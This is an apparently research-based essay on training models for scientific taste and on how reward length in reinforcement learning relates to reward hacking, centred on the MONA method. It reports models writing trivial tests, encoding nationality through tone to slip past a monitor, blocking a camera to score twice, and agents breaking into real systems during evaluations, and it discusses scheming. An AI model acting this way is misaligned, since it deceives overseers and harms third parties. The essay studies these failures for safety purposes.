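A model that can copy good judgement doesn't need to discover it on its own. Pretraining data already includes many arguments about which ideas are promising, but these don't seem to be enough. In Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, eleven leading models judged research pitches in management and barely beat chance. Models fine-tuned on journals' publication decisions did better. Editors' decisions are therefore a usable record of judgement, and many are available without running new experiments. But they reflect what editors accept, and an accepted paper can still turn out to be unimportant.

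Preference scores from experts have a similar limit. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while a human expert would agree on an estimated 77%. The researchers reached that level only after discussing their disagreements and dropping judgements they weren't confident about. A model trained on such scores could approach the experts' judgement but would also learn their shared mistakes.

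A critic could in principle go further, because it learns from the results of finished projects. The May 2026 LessWrong essay *Reinforcement Learning, Agency and Taste*, which a mathematician wrote with Claude Opus 4.7, argues that training on outcomes similarly improves the model's own sense of which partial attempts are going well, and that occasional noisy feedback is enough to keep that sense accurate. People learn literary and scientific taste from similar feedback. The argument works for noise, which averages out, but not for a consistent bias, such as a preference for research that produces quick results, because more feedback of the same kind would only strengthen the bias.

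The essay began as an answer to podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's question about why predictions of a slowdown in reinforcement learning had not clearly come true. It argues that developing taste requires control over what one learns from. A child who chooses her own science project finds out whether her question was a good one, but an assigned project teaches her only how to carry out projects. Pretraining gives a model no such choice, and according to the essay, later training probably cannot fully make up for this. The essay cites a classic experiment in which two kittens received the same visual input, one by walking and the other by riding in a carriage, and only the walking kitten developed normal coordination.

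Analogies with children and kittens are weak evidence about language models, and the journal experiment suggests the opposite. Gong and colleagues' models improved at judging ideas by studying other people's decisions, without carrying out projects of their own. But judging a finished pitch may be easier than coming up with one, and the essay's claim is about taste that breaks with accepted opinion. To learn when editors and experts are wrong, a model needs results from the world, including results that arrive late, because it can't learn this from the editors' decisions or the experts' preferences.

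## Safety effects of rewarding whole long episodes

Results that arrive late in a task can correct a supervisor's mistaken opinion, but training on them also reinforces every step that raised the final score, including steps the supervisor would have rejected or failed to understand. The length over which training assigns reward therefore affects safety as well as training cost.

The main danger is reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces it to proxies, such as passing unit tests as a stand-in for working code. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes single-step hacks from multi-step hacks, in which getting the high score requires at least two steps.

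Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A reviewer checks only whether the tests are correct, and correct tests earn 0.1. The program earns a reward equal to the share of tests it passes. The agent's programs pass 60% of thorough tests and 100% of trivial ones, so episodes with correct tests score 0.7 if the tests are thorough and 1.1 if they are trivial. If the agent writes each kind half the time, the average score is 0.9, and writing trivial tests has an advantage of +0.2 even though the reviewer scores both kinds the same.

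More accurate credit assignment would make this worse. A good critic, or restarts from mid-episode, would correctly show that trivial tests raise the score, so training would reinforce them sooner.

### Crediting each step alone

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes later rewards from a step's credit. Leaving out discounting, the quantity that training tries to raise through the action at step $i$ is

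$$\sum_{j=i}^{T} r_j \ \text{ in ordinary training, and } \ r^I_i + r^A_i \ \text{ in MONA.}$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a program or another model, but must not base the approval on what the action led to. A step ends when the environment responds or gives a reward, so an agent's step is usually one turn.

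The trainer runs full episodes as usual, cuts them into one-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward and makes an ordinary policy-gradient update. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight instead of from results. In the example, both kinds of test now earn 0.1, so MONA removes the reason to learn to write trivial tests, though it doesn't punish them.

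Process rewards also score individual steps, but ordinary training still adds later rewards to each step's score. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether that difference matters by using the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training in three environments.

The first was a version of the test-writing task, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers prompted the model to program badly so that training had something to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was reward hacking heavily. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward and wrote better programs.

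In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a score of +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, the best possible average without using nationality was 0.4. The model given ordinary training exceeded that and hardly ever triggered a monitor for mentions of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but warning about the same figures when the teacher was English. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its score.

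The monitor may not have taught the model to hide the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third environment was a four-by-four grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original researchers' released data. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour.

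Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised in this grid. With accurate approval, an agent optimising one step ahead behaved as intended, and agents optimising further ahead blocked the camera more often. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could optimise further ahead before it began to block it.

### What short credit gives up

MONA depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval equals the expected future score under the best possible policy, Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds a best policy. If it equals the expected future score when an expert policy π takes over after the current step, MONA chooses

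$$\arg\max_a Q_\pi(s,a),$$

the action with the best result if the expert does everything afterwards. The agent then does at least as well as the expert, and possibly better, but each choice looks only one step beyond what the expert would do.

Suppose redesigning the software on the first day of a project would raise the chance of success from 40% to 70%, but the overseer expects it to waste time. MONA trains the agent not to redesign, while an agent trained on outcomes could learn that redesigning works. Farquhar and colleagues' own example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant.

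Rewarding individual steps is easier to supervise than rewarding whole long episodes, because each rewarded step has to make sense to the overseer at the time. Rewarding whole episodes can lead a model to strategies that no supervisor would have approved, either because they are better than anything people have thought of or because they exploit a flaw in the score. A surprising winning move in Go is a good one because the score is exact, but in most work the score is a proxy, so overseers can't tell from a high score alone which kind of strategy produced it.

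Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's foresight in the loan task by showing it results. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the resulting score as the approval. The hacking returned, because the model learned to slant its summaries to sway the copy. MONA therefore can't use step scores that come from finishing the episode many times, as in Math-Shepherd, even though some of the most accurate methods of credit assignment use such scores. The researchers expect that the best compromise will often be an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what follows.

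Heath tried replacing the perfect overseer in the grid with a trained classifier. In the best run, the agent showed no hacking but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little opportunity to hack. This was also a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

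MONA also can't prevent hacks that fit within one step, such as a program that hard-codes the expected test outputs. Steps have to be small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be a severe limit for very capable systems. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current models, where they consider better monitoring sufficient.

### Episode length and aims beyond training

Reward hacking concerns the score within an episode. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether longer episodes also make a model more likely to acquire goals about what happens after the episode ends. Such goals could lead a model to behave well in training to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He distinguishes training on long episodes from using short episodes to produce long-term goals.

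Training on month-long episodes directly rewards attention to consequences within the month, but not to later ones. It penalises a model that gives up reward within the month for a more distant aim, unless the model is already scheming. The same reasoning applies to five-minute episodes.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that long episodes raise the risk somewhat. A model trained on them gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and predicts them better, so it would need fewer new habits of thought to become a schemer. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about the next year is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about the next five minutes, but he doesn't know how to justify it. Even a model that wants only reward within the episode becomes more dangerous as episodes lengthen, because it has more time to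 gain reward by seizing control of the scoring.

In the other case, waiting for results takes too long. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't run many year-long episodes, so it might reward short pieces of work according to how much it expects them to contribute. If this works, the model acquires an aim that extends beyond its episodes, as its developers intended. If it fails, the model may just learn to please the evaluator. The evaluator may also be unable to tell a profitable plan from an equally profitable one that does great harm, whereas someone who waited for the results could. Carlsmith thinks this makes it easier to instil the wrong long-term goal by accident.

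MONA's approval is a reward of this second kind. It removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, but it still trains the model to take actions that look useful for the distant future. If Carlsmith is right, it therefore doesn't clearly reduce the risk that the model develops long-term goals. His argument is conceptual, and he presents no experiments comparing episode lengths.

### The argument for less reinforcement learning

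Reward hacking became a practical concern in 2026 after several incidents, including one in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and others in which Claude models hacked real organisations while attempting evaluation tasks. The LessWrong post *We need to RL less* (2026) blames the amount and difficulty of reinforcement learning. Developers choose tasks that the model fails almost every time, and the post argues that training on them weakens any trait that doesn't raise the score, including honesty and respect for rules. It proposes training on tasks that the model passes about once in four attempts.

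One reply quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who similarly argues that models pick up human decency by imitating human text and that reinforcement learning gradually dilutes it. Other readers doubted that developers would accept weaker models. One had asked Claude Fable how a video game mechanic worked, and when no web page explained it, the model found the game's decompiled code and worked out the answer. The author replied that models that hack less might be useful enough to make up for the lost ability. Another reader suggested that easier tasks might each teach less but do much less harm, so a developer could reach the same ability by training on more of them. The reader had no data on this, and the incidents don't show which part of training caused the models' behavior.

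A rival explanation is that the cause is the tasks rather than the amount of training. In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), 1a3orn notes that even carefully built graders contain errors. An audit of part of SWE-bench Verified found that 18.8% of the examined tasks tested for features that the task description never mentioned. A model trained on such tasks has to guess what the grader tests for.

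1a3orn also suggests why long tasks could be worse. A good engineer who gets stuck tells the client, but many training environments have no client and never reward an admission of failure. Developers can easily build short tasks that do, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. But if they never include tasks that the model discovers are impossible only after 10 million tokens, it may learn never to give up after working for a long time. 1a3orn calls these explanations speculative.

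According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and OpenAI made a similar two-week pause.

### Whether length itself is to blame

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to hack. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding environments with exploitable graders. Its hacking rate on a separate set of impossible coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The model still learned to hack when it was first trained on rules that forbade gaming evaluations. The graders rewarded hacking, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning with sound graders would teach it.

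Models can also learn to hack from short episodes. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), reinforcement learning raised one model's rate of exploit-like solutions to short programming problems from 3% to 17%. Models differ in how readily they learn to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that hacking was unexpectedly difficult to produce through reinforcement learning, possibly because Qwen 3 models don't readily generalize it from one coding problem to another.

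Models hack more on longer tasks in several benchmarks, but these benchmarks vary the length of the test, not of the training episodes. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models chains of one to seven steps and found that exploits jumped at five steps. The fifth step was also the first that the models couldn't check, so length may not have caused the jump. A separate comparison used harder versions of the tasks with the same exploits available. Honest solutions to these took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12, and exploit rates rose for every model, for example from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But the harder versions also had tighter time limits and more hidden checks.

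*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build software ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel, and measured the gap between the shares of visible and hidden tests passed. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Some agents cheated outright, including one whose "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But an honest attempt can also produce a gap if the program's parts don't work together, so the trend doesn't measure cheating alone.

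Long tasks make cheating less work than an honest attempt. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents on software work lasting hours, attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. None earned any reward, so good graders can still avoid rewarding cheating on tasks this long.

The grid experiment in *MONA* comes closest to isolating the effect of length, because it changed only how far ahead the agent optimised. However, it did not vary the length of the episodes, and it used a toy world. None of these studies trained copies of a language model on episodes of different lengths, with the same difficulty and the same grader, and then compared how often the copies hacked the reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) still lists training over many turns as future work.

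There is better evidence that difficulty matters. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Including easier problems reduced reward hacking.

The group comparison may explain why. Suppose one of 16 attempts at a problem cheats and passes. If every honest attempt fails, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +3.87. If eight honest attempts also pass, all nine get +0.88. Long tasks usually have low success rates, so they could encourage hacking in this way even if length had no effect of its own. Lengthening tasks gradually, so that the model keeps passing some of them honestly, might reduce both hacking and the cost of training.
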